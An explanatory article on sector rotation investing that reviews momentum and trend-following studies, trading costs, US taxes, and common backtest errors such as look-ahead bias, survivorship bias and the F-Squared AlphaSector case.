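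The rule is simple to compute. The investor ranks all industries by their return over the past six months, buys the top three and sells the bottom three short, as Alpha Architect's *industry classification and the momentum factor* describes, and then typically holds them for another six months. Another common version, called 12–1 momentum, uses the past twelve months but leaves out the latest one:

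12–1 momentum = (1 + return over 12 months) ÷ (1 + return in the latest month) − 1

An industry that gained 20% over twelve months, including 4% in the latest month, has a 12–1 momentum of 1.20 ÷ 1.04 − 1, or 15.4%. Researchers often leave out the latest month because individual shares tend to reverse part of one month's movement in the next.

Two investors who both follow momentum can end up holding different sectors if they measure past returns over different periods. In April 2024, Advisor Perspectives' *Industry Momentum* (2024) listed Energy as the best sector over the past three months and Real Estate as the worst. Over twelve months, the best was Communications and the worst was Utilities.

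Later evidence supports industry momentum, at least before costs. Chava and colleagues found that Moskowitz and Grinblatt's rule returned an average of 10.36% a year from 1985 to 2014. This is a good test because about half of those years came after the original paper. Doeswijk and van Vliet also found significant returns from momentum in global sectors, both over one month and in the 12–1 version, and the returns continued after other researchers published the effect.

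Momentum rules did worse with funds that investors can buy. LeCompte's *Exploiting Industry Momentum Via ETFs?* describes a test with sector ETFs from July 2000 to November 2007, in which the strategy earned abnormal returns of about 5% a year before costs but none after them. That is a short period, and ETFs have become cheaper to trade since then.

### Rotating by past alpha

If a sector rose only because it is risky, its past return is weak evidence of its quality, so an investor might rank sectors by past alpha instead. Sarwar, Mateus and Todorovic (2017), in *US Sector Rotation with Five-Factor Fama-French Alphas*, estimated the alpha of ten American sectors over the previous 36 months. Each month they held every sector with a positive alpha.

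From 1967 to 2014 this rule earned 11.07% a year, compared with a reported 5.67% for the S&P 500. But the S&P 500 figure is much too low. The index rose from about 80 at the end of 1966 to 2,059 at the end of 2014, which is 7% a year before dividends and about 10% with them. Compared with that 10%, the rule's advantage falls from 5.4 percentage points a year to about 1.

The paper's figures suggest that the alphas added nothing. The reported Sharpe ratio and standard deviation imply that the rule earned about 0.57% a month above Treasury bills. The ten sectors earned an average of 0.57% a month above bills from 1964 to 2014, so an investor who ignored the alphas and split money equally between the sectors would have earned about as much.

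Sarwar and colleagues repeated the test with six sector ETFs from 1999 to 2014. The rule earned 5.53% a year, and they report that trading costs could have reached 1.48% per trade before the rule's Sharpe ratio fell to that of the S&P 500. Their benchmark return of 2.05% is again too low, because the index returned about 5% a year with dividends. A version that also shorted sectors with negative alphas earned only 0.52% a year. Another version moved to Treasury bills in recessions and did much better, but it used official NBER recession dates that investors did not have at the time.

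### Following trends in 48 industries

Momentum rules compare industries with each other. Trend-following rules instead hold each industry only while its own price is rising, so they can leave the stock market altogether. *A Century of Profitable Industry Trends*, a 2024 paper by Carlo Zarattini and Gary Antonacci, makes the most striking claim for such a rule, which it tests on 48 American industries from July 1926 to March 2024.

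The rule buys an industry when its price rises above an upper band, which is the lower of two numbers:

- the highest closing price of the last few weeks
- the average recent price plus a multiple of the average daily price movement

Suppose an industry's recent high is 105, its average price is 100, its average daily movement is 1 and the multiple is 3. The upper band is then 103, and the investor buys if the industry closes at or above it. The investor sells at a lower band, built the same way from recent lows. If the lower band rises from 97 to 108 as the price climbs, the selling price also rises to 108, and it never moves down while the investor holds the industry.

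The investor gives more weight to less volatile industries, so an industry with half the daily volatility of another gets twice the weight. The investor can borrow as much as they own, bringing total holdings to 200% of the portfolio. Any money not invested in industries goes into Treasury bills.

LeCompte's *Industry Trend-following over the Long Run* reports that the rule earned 18.5% a year before costs, compared with 9.7% for the market. The paper's abstract, quoted in Blay's *Unlocking the Power of Trend Following and Relative Strength*, gives Sharpe ratios of 1.46 for the rule and 0.63 for the market. It also reports similar results for 31 sector ETFs over the past 20 years. The two Sharpe ratios match the reported returns only if the Treasury bill return was not subtracted. If bills returned about 3% a year, subtracting that would lower the ratios to roughly 1.2 and 0.4, which is still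 a very large difference.

Investors may have been unable to earn part of the older profit. In the early decades, many small companies' shares did not trade every day, so an industry's calculated price took several days to reflect news. This made the price appear to follow a trend, much as monthly averaging does, but investors could not have bought at the outdated prices.

In *Refining and Robust Backtesting of A Century of Profitable Industry Trends*, a student project at Columbia University, Massaad, Moawad and colleagues (2024) tested modified versions of the rule on data from 2000 onwards. They were concerned that Zarattini and Antonacci had set the rule's parameters using the whole history, which leaves no data for an out-of-sample test. Their results include the following annual returns.

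| Version | 2000–2015 | 2016–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 4.4% | 16.8% | −0.1% |
| New band lengths and volatility target | 13.4% | 22.9% | −3.1% |
| Equal weights for industries | 5.2% | 15.4% | −0.9% |
| Spare cash in the S&P 500 | 17.8% | 10.6% | – |
| Weakest industries excluded | – | 15.4% | −5.9% |

The version that put spare cash in the S&P 500 beat the market by 13 points a year in 2000–2015 and trailed it by 6 points in 2016–2020. Massaad and colleagues suggest that they fitted it too closely to the earlier years. That may be right, but the version with new band lengths, which they also tuned on the earlier years, beat the market by 6 points in 2016–2020. It is also odd that holding spare cash in the S&P 500 went so badly in years when the index did very well, so the result may partly reflect a calculation error.

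Some versions did better than their returns alone suggest. The equal-weight version trailed the market in 2016–2020, but it took much less market risk, with a beta of 0.54, and had an alpha of 5.9%. The latest results are more worrying, because every version had a negative alpha, between about −6% and −10%, in the part of 2023–2024 for which the students report alphas.

The students' most realistic test was a walk-forward analysis. They chose the parameters with the highest Sharpe ratio over five years, used them for the following year, then moved both periods forward a year and repeated. The combined result trailed the market. They blame more closely correlated sectors, more efficient markets and the rule's cautious position sizes, but did not test any of these explanations. Choosing new parameters every year may also have hurt the result, because parameters can perform best over five years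 by luck.

### How much signals weaken after publication

Doeswijk and van Vliet also compared how the seven sector signals performed before and after researchers first published them. On average, performance fell by about a third after publication.

The best strategy reported in LeCompte's *Persistently Effective Sector Selection Variables* combined one-month momentum, 12–1 momentum and a seasonal rule that favours defensive sectors in summer. Each signal gave a sector up to four points. The investor bought sectors with more than 9 points, shorted those with fewer than 3, and closed a position when its score crossed 6. This earned 12.9% a year before costs. The investor replaced the whole portfolio about five times a year, and paying 0.60% each time reduced the return to 9.9%.

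If this strategy's return before costs fell by a third, from 12.9% to 8.6%, its net return would fall by more than 40%, from 9.9% to 5.6%, because trading costs would stay at 3 percentage points. The investor would still bear a standard deviation of about 17% a year.

Signals can weaken because investors trade on them after publication, or because part of the original result was luck. The average decline does not show how much each cause contributed. It also does not correct for hindsight in the combined strategy, whose three signals the researchers chose from seven after seeing which ones had worked.

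## What is left after trading costs and taxes?

An investor who moves money from banks to utilities may have to pay several costs:

- **Bid-ask spread:** the gap between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell a fund and the highest price at which anyone offers to buy it. Buyers pay about half the spread above the midpoint and sellers receive about half below it, so selling one fund and buying another costs about one full spread on the amount moved.
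- **Commission:** the broker's charge per trade. Most large American online brokers now charge nothing for ETFs.
- **Price impact:** a large order uses up the best offers and pushes the price against the investor.
- **Fund fees:** the fund manager deducts these from the fund's assets all year.
- **Execution gap:** the difference between the closing price in a backtest and the price the investor gets.
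- **Borrowing fees:** short sellers pay these to the owner of the shares, along with any dividends.
- **Tax:** many countries tax gains when the investor sells, and the United States taxes quick gains at higher rates.

### Current costs of funds and shares

The table compares three sector funds with individual shares. The fund figures date from September to December 2026 and come from State Street, which runs the Select Sector funds, and iShares, BlackRock's fund brand. The share figures are for April and come from the trading firm Virtu's *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026). The last column shows the yearly fee plus the spread for an investor who switches everything once a month.

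| Investment | Yearly fee | Median spread | Fee plus 12 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Select Sector fund | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.32% |
| NYSE Technology fund | 0.35% | 0.04% | 0.83% |
| Oil and gas exploration fund | 0.37% | 0.06% | 1.09% |
| Typical S&P 500 share | – | 0.064% | 0.77% |
| Typical small-company share (Russell 2000 index) | – | 0.214% | 2.57% |

The large financial fund has a spread of about one cent on a $57 share, so trading $10,000 costs about $2. Small investors often pay less. The trade publication Global Trading reports that their orders at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, typically cost 44.5% of the quoted spread in October 2025.

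Large investors also have to consider price impact. A common rule of thumb is

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ a normal day's trading)

An order for 1% of a day's trading in a share that typically moves 2% a day would therefore push the price by about 0.2%, three times the spread of a typical S&P 500 share. Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape* (2026) reports that in the third quarter the number of shares on offer at quoted prices in the 500 largest American companies fell to its lowest level of the year, despite record trading volume.

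The gap between the price an investor trades at and the price a backtest assumes can be larger than the spread. On 27 November 2026, the financial fund's holdings were worth $57.13 per fund share, but the midpoint between the best bid and ask prices was $57.18. An investor who bought at the midpoint paid 0.09% more than a backtest based on the index would assume. These gaps tend to cancel out over many trades. In 2025, the fund closed above the value of its holdings on 126 days and below it on 124.

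Spreads also widen in a crisis, when many rules give sell signals. The State Street report *Filed Pursuant To Rule 433* lists a spread of 0.05% for the financial fund during the crash of March 2020. The *SPDR Trading Report* for May 2020 lists much wider spreads, of 0.11% to 0.36%, for six narrower industry funds, including aerospace and software.

### Why academic industry portfolios cost more

Many of the studies that reported large gains used academic industry portfolios, which no fund tracks exactly. An investor who copies the long-short portfolio of Rapach and colleagues has to trade the shares of hundreds of companies, many of them small.

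An investor who moves $10,000 from one large sector ETF to another trades $20,000 and pays about $2 in spread. An investor who holds $10,000 of industry portfolios long and $10,000 short, and replaces half of each side in a month, also trades $20,000. Institutions commonly pay 0.15% to 0.30% of the value of each share trade, according to *Enhanced indexation using both equity assets and index options* (2025), which would cost the long-short investor $30 to $60. Borrowing $10,000 of shares at 0.5% a year, a plausible rate for large companies, would add about $4 a month, and scarce shares cost far more to borrow.

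Part of the difference comes from institutions' large orders, which move prices. But an investor too small to move prices could hardly hold several hundred companies in the right proportions. If trading costs 0.15% to 0.30% of the amount traded and half of Rapach and colleagues' portfolio were replaced every month, it would keep only 0.8 to 4.4 points of its 8% alpha, before borrowing fees.

### Turnover and break-even trading cost

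Turnover is the sum of all purchases and sales in a period as a share of the portfolio:

turnover = sum of |weight after trading − weight just before trading|, over all holdings

An investor who sells funds worth 60% of the portfolio and buys others with the money has a turnover of 120%, counting both sales and purchases. Some researchers count only one side, which gives 60%.

Price changes move a portfolio's weights away from their targets between trades. Suppose an investor aims to hold two sectors in equal amounts, and one gains 20% while the other stays flat. The weights drift to 54.5% and 45.5%, and restoring the equal split requires 9% turnover, although the target never changed. *Dynamic Scenario-Based Portfolio Optimization for Multi-Asset ETFs* (2026) found that such drift forced trades even when its model barely changed the desired weights. The cost formula in *How do standard time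 series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) subtracts the previous period's chosen weights, so it leaves out the cost of these trades.

The effect of costs is then

gain after costs = gain before costs − turnover × cost per dollar traded

The break-even trading cost is the cost per dollar traded at which the gain after costs is zero:

break-even trading cost = gain before costs ÷ turnover

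Suppose a rule beats its benchmark by 4 points a year before costs, with a monthly turnover of 120%. Its yearly turnover is 12 × 1.2 = 14.4 times the portfolio, so trading costs of 4% ÷ 14.4, or about 0.28% of the amount traded, would cancel the gain. At a cost of 0.05%, the investor loses 0.7 points a year and keeps 3.3. At 0.3%, costs take 4.3 points, more than the whole gain.

If each purchase and each sale has its own cost, dividing by one-sided turnover would give a break-even cost of 0.56%, twice the right figure. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) avoids this error by calculating the break-even cost from both sides, though it reports one-sided turnover.

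### How the holding period changes the answer

The next table shows how much of a portfolio would go to trading costs in a year if the investor replaced the whole portfolio at each trade.

| Cost per dollar traded | Daily switches | Monthly switches | Yearly switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.30% | 78% | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Daily forecasts therefore need a far larger advantage than monthly ones. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) tested eleven models that ranked shares and replaced 34% to 72% of each side of the portfolio every day. Ten of them lost money before costs. The other would have made money only if buying and selling together cost less than 0.0049%, about a quarter of the spread of the large financial fund.

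*TradingMoE* (2026) reports a much better result for a system that combines several forecasting models. It traded about 130% of the portfolio every day and made money until costs reached roughly 0.28% per dollar traded. To break even at that cost, it must have earned about 0.36% a day before costs, which compounds to around 150% a year. It would be unwise to expect such a rate to last. For an investor who could have held an index fund instead, the relevant limit is the cost at which the system's return falls to the fund's, which is lower than 0.28% whenever the index rose.

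Trading costs hardly matter when holding periods are very long. *Portfolio Optimization and Tail-Risk Analytics of Actively Managed ETFs* (2026) tested portfolios with a turnover of about 3% a year. A cost of 0.5% of the amount traded reduced the final value of one portfolio from 114.68 to 114.64.

### Trading a day late

A backtest often assumes that the investor trades at the same closing price that the forecast used. To check whether a result depends on this, a researcher can repeat the backtest with every trade made a day later.

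Suppose a forecast is worth 0.30% over the five days after it appears, with daily gains of 0.15%, 0.08%, 0.04%, 0.02% and 0.01%, and a switch costs 0.10%. The investor earns 0.20% after costs by trading at once but only 0.05% by trading a day late. If the 0.30% were instead spread evenly over a month of 21 trading days, trading a day late would lose only about 0.01%.

If a rule earns much less when the researcher delays its trades, either the investor would have to act very quickly or the profit was never available. For example, a rule that exploits outdated prices in old industry data looks profitable only when the trades are not delayed.

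### Trading less often

An investor can save money by trading only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. If a switch costs 0.10% and the new sector should do better by 0.06% a month, the switch is a mistake if the advantage lasts one month but worthwhile if it lasts six. The condition is

expected monthly gain × months it should last > cost of switching

A simpler method is to require a higher rank to buy a sector than to keep it. Suppose an investor holds the top three of eleven sectors, and one sector ranks third, fourth, third, fifth and third in successive months. Under a strict top-three rule, the investor buys it three times and sells it twice. If the investor sells only when a sector falls below sixth place, they buy it once and hold it throughout.

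Novy-Marx and Velikov (2014), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, found that this was the most effective simple way to reduce costs for strategies that trade individual shares. Most strategies with one-sided turnover below 50% a month remained profitable after costs, at least when designed to limit those costs, but few with higher turnover did. The example rule's one-sided turnover of 60% would exceed that threshold. ETF investors can sustain more turnover because they pay less per dollar traded.

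Investors have to weigh this saving against the gains they miss by trading less. Suppose a buffer halves the example rule's turnover and cuts its gain before costs from 4% to 3.5%. At a cost of 0.3%, the investor would earn 1.3 points a year more than the benchmark, instead of 0.3 points less. At a cost of 0.05%, the buffer would reduce the gain after costs from 3.3 to 3.1 points.

Researchers can also make such a rule look better than it is by choosing its settings after seeing the results. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019) examined published strategies for picking shares. Choosing the best settings for each strategy raised the average return after costs from 0.05% to 0.38% a month in the original data, but the average was only 0.13% a month after publication.

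Each year, Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, used only earlier data to find signals that had lowered their strategy's Sharpe ratio after costs, and gave those signals less weight. Some of these signals had caused a lot of trading. The change cut the daily turnover of their neural network's portfolio from 26.7% to 13.0%, and its Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83 over 2006–2024. At their trading cost of 0.05% per dollar traded, the lower turnover saved about 1.7 percentage points of return a year.

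### Why today's costs overstate past profits

A backtest that applies today's trading costs to earlier decades understates what investors would have paid. The financial sector fund opened in December 1998, and before such funds existed, investors had to buy the shares of each company. In the 1960s, the New York Stock Exchange set minimum commissions, and buying 100 shares at $40 cost $39, or about 1%. At that rate, the example rule would have cost 14.4% a year to follow and lost more than 10 points.

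Trading costs also fell during the ETF era. CXO Advisory, LeCompte's research site, describes a study in which the average spread investors paid on a fund tracking the Dow Jones index fell from 0.075% in 1998–2005 to 0.021% in 2006–2014.

Using the right cost for each year solves only part of the problem, because high costs also affect returns before costs. A pattern worth 4% a year could survive in the 1960s because nobody could trade on it profitably. If trading had been as cheap as it is now, competition among investors would probably have removed much of the gain. For the stock market as a whole, *A Century of Stock Market Liquidity and Trading Costs* estimates that, all else equal, shares' average return above safe assets, before costs, is perhaps 1% lower than in the early 1900s because trading became cheaper. The most informative backtest years are therefore the recent ones, when costs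 were close to today's.

### A taxable and a tax-exempt investor

In the United States, investors pay ordinary income tax rates on gains from assets they held for a year or less, according to the Internal Revenue Service's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*. These rates go up to 37% in 2026, according to the Bradford Tax Institute's *2026 Capital Gains Rates*. For longer holdings the rate is 0%, 15% or 20%. A single person with a taxable income between $49,451 and $545,500 pays 15%, according to NerdWallet's *Capital Gains Tax*.

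Suppose two investors each put $10,000 into the example rule for ten years. The benchmark gains 8% a year, and the rule gains 11.3% after trading costs of 0.05% per dollar traded. One investor uses a retirement account, which pays no tax on trades. The other pays 24% tax on short-term gains and 15% on long-term gains. For simplicity, all returns come from rising prices, and the rule's gains are all short-term. An investor who instead buys and holds the benchmark pays tax only when selling after ten years.

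| Value after ten years | Tax-exempt | Taxable |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $29,100 | $22,800 |
| Buy and hold | $21,600 | $19,900 |
| Advantage of the rule | $7,500 | $2,900 |

Tax reduces the rule's advantage by about 60%. A taxable investor who follows the rule pays a higher rate than one who buys and holds, and loses the growth on money paid in tax every year. To match buy and hold after tax, the rule would have to beat it by 1.3 percentage points a year after trading costs but before tax.

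The hurdle is much higher for investors with high incomes. According to Experian's *Short-Term vs. Long-Term Capital Gains Tax*, an extra 3.8% tax may apply to the investment income of single people who earn more than $200,000. Someone who pays 40.8% on short-term gains and 23.8% on long-term ones would need to beat buy and hold by 3.0 points a year, almost the rule's entire gain after trading costs.

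Tax also affects when it makes sense to sell. An investor in the 24% bracket with a 10% gain after eleven months would save about 0.9% of the original investment by waiting until the gain is long-term. Selling now is worthwhile only if the new sector is forecast to beat the current one by more than that over the remaining weeks.

American investors can use losses to offset taxable gains, but they can deduct only $3,000 a year of any remaining loss from other income and have to carry the rest forward. They also have to postpone deducting a loss if they buy the same fund back within 30 days, which could easily happen under a rule that sells a sector fund one month and buys it back the next.

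## Which mistakes make a backtest look better than it is?

A strategy that is profitable after trading costs and taxes in a backtest can still fail in practice because the backtest overstated its gain before costs. Most of the common mistakes involve using information that no investor had at the time, such as a revised economic figure or the following week's price. Others involve leaving out losses or comparing the strategy with a benchmark that is too weak.

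### Economic figures that were not yet known

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of most economic figures weeks after the period ends, then revise it. On 30 January 2009, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real GDP Declines 3.8 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009) gave a first estimate that American output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. Four weeks later, *Real GDP Declines 6.2 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009) raised the rate of decline to 6.2%, and later revisions took it above 8%.

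Suppose a rule sells shares when output falls at a rate of more than 5%. A careless backtest uses today's revised figure for the last quarter of 2008 and dates it to the end of that quarter, so it sells on 31 December, when the S&P 500 stood at 903. A real investor would have had no signal until 27 February 2009, when the index closed at 735, so the backtest avoids a 19% fall that the investor would have suffered. A backtest that allowed for the publication delay but still used the revised figure would sell on 30 January at 826, avoiding the 11% fall between then and 27 February.

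Look-ahead bias from revised economic figures usually makes a rule look better than it is, because revised figures describe the economy better than first estimates do and so fit the share prices of the time more closely. Researchers can avoid it by using the figures as agencies first published them, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps in an archive called ALFRED, or by using predictors that nobody revises, such as interest rates.

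### Recession dates

Official recession dates arrive even later. The table compares the NBER's turning points with the dates it announced them, taken from its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*. The last column shows the change in the S&P 500, excluding dividends, from the end of the turning-point month to the announcement.

| Turning point | Announced | Delay | S&P 500 in between |
|---|---|---|---|
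| Start, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 11 months | −44% |
| End, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months | +24% |
| Start, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 3 months | +9% |
| End, April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 months | +46% |

By the time the NBER announced the start of the 2020 recession, the recession had been over for more than a month.

A backtest that holds cash between the official start and end dates avoids a 37% fall in the first of these recessions. An investor who waited for those dates to be announced would have sold on 1 December 2008 and bought back in September 2010, missing a 40% rise in the index. The same investor would have missed a 32% rise in 2020 and 2021.

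A short delay does less damage. CXO Advisory describes an earlier 60-year study in which rotating sectors with the business cycle beat the market by 2.3% a year before costs if the investor knew every turning point. The gain was 2.2% if the investor was one month late and 1.8% if two months late. But none of the four announcements above came within three months of the turning point. A backtest that uses recession dates should therefore change sectors on the day of the announcement, or use a signal that investors could calculate at the time.

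### Sectors that did not exist yet

S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI have changed the list of sectors three times in the past decade or so:

- **2016:** Real estate companies left Financials in September and became a sector of their own.
- **2018:** Communication Services replaced Telecommunication Services, and took in companies such as Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta) from Technology.
- **2023:** Visa, Mastercard and PayPal moved from Technology to Financials after the close on 17 March, a date that S&P Dow Jones Indices (2022) had announced a year earlier. UBS counts 14 companies in the S&P 500 that changed sector.

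According to *GICS Reveals Sector Shifts For 2023* (2022), payment companies made up more than 5% of the largest technology sector fund before they left it. State Street Global Advisors' *2023 GICS Changes* calls the 2016 and 2018 changes more significant because they created new sectors.

A researcher who applies today's sector lists to old prices uses information that investors did not have at the time. In 2017 the S&P 500's telecommunication sector, which consisted of telephone companies such as AT&T and Verizon, lost 1.25%. Alphabet's shares rose 33% that year and Facebook's rose 53%. Both companies are now listed under Communication Services, so the researcher would find a large gain in a sector that no investor could have bought in 2017. Index providers put such companies in that sector largely because they had grown so much, and in 2017 nobody could be sure that they would.

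The mistake can also make a rule look worse. In the yearly returns that S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes, Real Estate ranks first in 2006, 2010 and 2014. The index began on 19 September 2016, and Pathak notes that all earlier figures are back-tested. A rule that always holds the previous year's best sector would have picked Real Estate for 2007, 2011 and 2015 and turned $100 into $96 over those three years. With the ten sectors that existed at the time, the rule would have picked Telecommunications, Consumer Discretionary and Utilities and turned $100 into $113.

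Even a model trained on the official series can go wrong, because a sector may behave differently after the companies in it change. In 2008 telecommunication shares fell 30%, less than the market's 37%. In 2022 Communication Services fell 40%, more than twice as much as the market. A model trained on the earlier years would have treated a group of internet companies as safe in a downturn.

A study that reports eleven sectors before 2016 without explaining how it built them has probably applied a later list of sectors to earlier data. Researchers can avoid this by assigning each company to the sector it was in on the date of the simulated trade, and by leaving out any sector whose index did not yet exist.

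### Companies and funds that disappeared

Survivorship bias comes from testing a rule only on companies or funds that still exist. Suppose a sector contained ten companies of equal size, of which eight gained 50% and two went bankrupt. Investors who held all ten earned 20%, but a researcher who uses only the eight survivors finds a gain of 50%. The error is largest in sectors that have had a crisis. Financials in the S&P 500 lost 55% in 2008, and a list of today's banks leaves out Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual. A rule that bought banks after they had fallen would look much safer when tested on that list than it really was.

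Official sector indices largely avoid survivorship bias, because their past returns include companies that later failed. Tests that build sectors from individual shares avoid it only if the researcher includes such companies too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, tested forecasting models on 439 companies from the S&P 500. On every day from 2010 to 2024, at least 422 of the 439 had prices. The index replaces roughly 20 companies a year, so the sample must leave out many that failed, shrank or were taken over. The researchers acknowledge that they did not track changes in membership. This probably makes their returns too high, but it matters little for their comparison of two versions of the same backtest on the same shares.

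Funds disappear as well. In 2011 Merrill Lynch wound up its HOLDRS, 17 fixed baskets of shares that mostly covered single industries. Six became ordinary ETFs and the other eleven closed. A researcher who starts from a list of today's industry funds will miss those eleven, and fund companies rarely close a fund that is doing well. A researcher can avoid this by starting from the list of shares or funds that investors could buy on each date, and including the final loss when one closes.

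### Trading at a price that had already gone

An investor cannot trade at the same closing price that produced the signal, because the signal is not complete until the market has closed. Zhang and colleagues measured how much such mistakes matter by adding them one at a time to an otherwise correct backtest, in which the investor traded at the next morning's opening price. The simulated investor held the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and paid trading costs of 0.05% of the value of each trade.

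Across four kinds of machine-learning model, trading at the same close raised the Sharpe ratio by an average of only 0.07 in the United States and 0.06 in China, because the investor in the correct backtest missed only the price movement between the close and the next morning. The related mistake of buying at the day's opening price using that day's high, low and closing prices raised the ratio by an average of 12 in the United States and 16 in China, while none of the correct backtests had a ratio above 0.93.

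The size of the error therefore depends on whether the simulated investor collects the price movement that created the signal. A strategy called AlphaSector, sold by the investment firm F-Squared, did exactly that with sector funds. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014), the strategy held up to nine sector ETFs and kept each one only while its trend was positive. For most of the backtest, the trend was positive if the fund's average price over the last 41 or 61 weeks had risen since the previous week. The change in such an average is

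change in the 41-week average = (this week's close − the close 41 weeks ago) ÷ 41

so the fund gets a buy signal in the week when its price climbs above the level of 41 weeks earlier. Suppose that level was 50, and that the fund closed at 49 last week and at 52 this week. An investor could buy at 52. F-Squared's backtest applied every signal one week early, so it bought at 49 and recorded a gain of 6% that had already happened.

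These gains added up over more than seven years. The table shows what $100,000 would have become between April 2001 and August 2008.

| Investment | Final value | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 with dividends | $128,000 | 3.4% |
| AlphaSector backtest, correct dates | $138,000 | 4.4% |
| AlphaSector backtest, one week early | $235,000 | 12.2% |

The error produced more than 90% of the advertised advantage over the index. An employee noticed it in September 2008, but F-Squared went on advertising the figures for five years and described them as "not backtested". The person who supplied the signals was 14 in 2001, when the strategy had supposedly begun. By June 2014 investors had $28.5 billion in AlphaSector products. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million, according to the SEC.

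Repeating the backtest with every trade a week later would have exposed this error immediately, because AlphaSector's advantage would have nearly vanished.

### Price indices without dividends

Leaving out dividends lowers the measured returns of some sectors more than others. ETF Research Center's *Utilities Select Sector SPDR* and *Technology Select Sector SPDR* give the returns of two large sector funds from December 1998 to October 2026, with and without dividends.

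| Fund | Price only, per year | With dividends, per year | $10,000, price only | $10,000, with dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 3.9% | 7.6% | $29,000 | $77,000 |
| Technology | 9.1% | 10.2% | $113,000 | $150,000 |

An investment in technology ended up worth almost four times as much as one in utilities on price alone, but about twice as much with dividends included. A backtest on price indices will therefore make a rule that favours technology look better than it was, and one that favours utilities look worse. At the end of October 2026, American utilities still had a dividend yield of 2.91%, compared with 1.13% for the American market (MSCI, 2026).

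A backtest looks better than it is if it counts dividends for the strategy but not for the benchmark. The S&P 500 gained 16.00% in 2012 according to YCharts' *S&P 500 Annual Total Return*, but 13.41% according to YCharts' *S&P 500 Annual Return*, which leaves out dividends. From 2000 to 2012, the index lost 3% without dividends and gained 24% with them. A strategy that made 10% over those thirteen years would seem to have beaten the market if the researcher used the series without dividends. A reader can check for this mistake by comparing the benchmark's return with published total returns for the same years. The backtest should also include interest on cash, since a market timer may hold cash for years.

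### Leaks between training and test data

Researchers usually train forecasting models on earlier years and test them on later ones. Information from the test years can still leak into training, most often through scaling, tuning or overlapping returns.

Many models need inputs of similar size, so researchers rescale the data first. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 400 over the whole period and the training years end when it reaches 200. If the researcher rescales the whole series to run from 0 to 1, the last training value becomes 0.33, which reveals that the index will go much higher. If the researcher rescales using only the training years, that value becomes 1 and contains no information about later prices.

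Scaling with the full data matters much less when the inputs are returns or similar measures, because their average and spread change slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the Sharpe ratio by an average of only 0.09 in the United States and slightly lowered it in China. Inputs that looked three days ahead, much as a centred average does, raised the ratio by 12 in the United States and 16 in China. A backtest that scales its data correctly can therefore still have much larger leaks. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) also notes that scaling each part of the data separately closes one leak but doesn't rule out others.

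Tuning causes a similar problem. If a researcher uses all years to choose the LASSO's penalty, the choice reflects what worked in the test years, so researchers have to choose such settings using the training years alone.

Overlapping returns are harder to spot. Suppose a model forecasts the next twelve months' return at the end of every month, and the test begins with the December 2015 forecast. The training data might include the November 2015 forecast, whose outcome runs from December 2015 to November 2016 and so shares eleven of its twelve months with the first test outcome. At the end of December 2015, an investor could have known the outcomes only of forecasts made up to December 2014, so the researcher has to drop the eleven forecasts in between from the training data.

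Random splits are much worse, because most test months then have a training month next to them. Suppose monthly returns were completely random and a model simply copied the twelve-month return of the month before. The copied return would cover the same months as the correct one, except for one month at each end. The model's R² would be about 1 − 2/12, or 83%, although it had no ability to predict returns. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems based on language models, recommends checking whether a model's results get worse when it is tested in strict time order.

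Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a leak of this kind with a neural network that forecast daily temperatures from the preceding days. In the faulty version, they cut the data into overlapping sequences before splitting them into training and test sets. With ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the data after training it on the rest, the error looked up to 20.5% smaller than it really was. With a single split between earlier and later data, where sequences can overlap at only one boundary, the difference was usually below 5%. Share returns are far harder to predict than temperatures, so even a small leak could improve a backtest more than the model's real forecasting ability does.

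Software can catch some of these mistakes. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test for AI agents that build trading strategies, uses programs to check each agent's data and backtest. It fails any run that uses information from after the simulated date. The checks use programs rather than language models because language models sometimes flag correct backtests as rigged.

### Choosing the years and the benchmark

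A backtest can avoid all these errors and still mislead if the researcher picks convenient years. The rule of holding the previous year's best S&P 500 sector shows how much the choice of years matters. The returns below include dividends but not trading costs. They come from S&P Dow Jones Indices through 2024 and from Novel Investor's *S&P 500 Sector Performance* for 2025. Real Estate counts as a sector only after 2016.

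| Years | Rule, per year | S&P 500, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2011 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 2012–2019 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 2020–2025 | 34.0% | 15.1% |
| 2001–2025 | 10.7% | 8.8% |
| 2001–2025 without 2022 | 8.8% | 10.1% |

A backtest's result can depend on the years chosen. The rule earned about half as much as the market in 2012–2019 but more than twice as much in 2020–2025. A single year can also reverse the comparison. By the end of 2021, $1 invested in 2001 had grown to $4.22 with the rule and $5.43 in the index. A year later, it was worth $6.99 with the rule and $4.45 in the index, because in 2022 the rule held energy shares, which gained 66% while the market lost 18%.

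The rule beat the index in 13 of the 25 years, about what chance would produce. It also beat the index in seven of the 16 possible ten-year periods, including all four that contain 2022. Testing a rule over every possible start and end year, as here, is the simplest way to detect a flattering choice of period. Researchers can avoid suspicion of such a choice by using all the available data and also showing the result without the best year.

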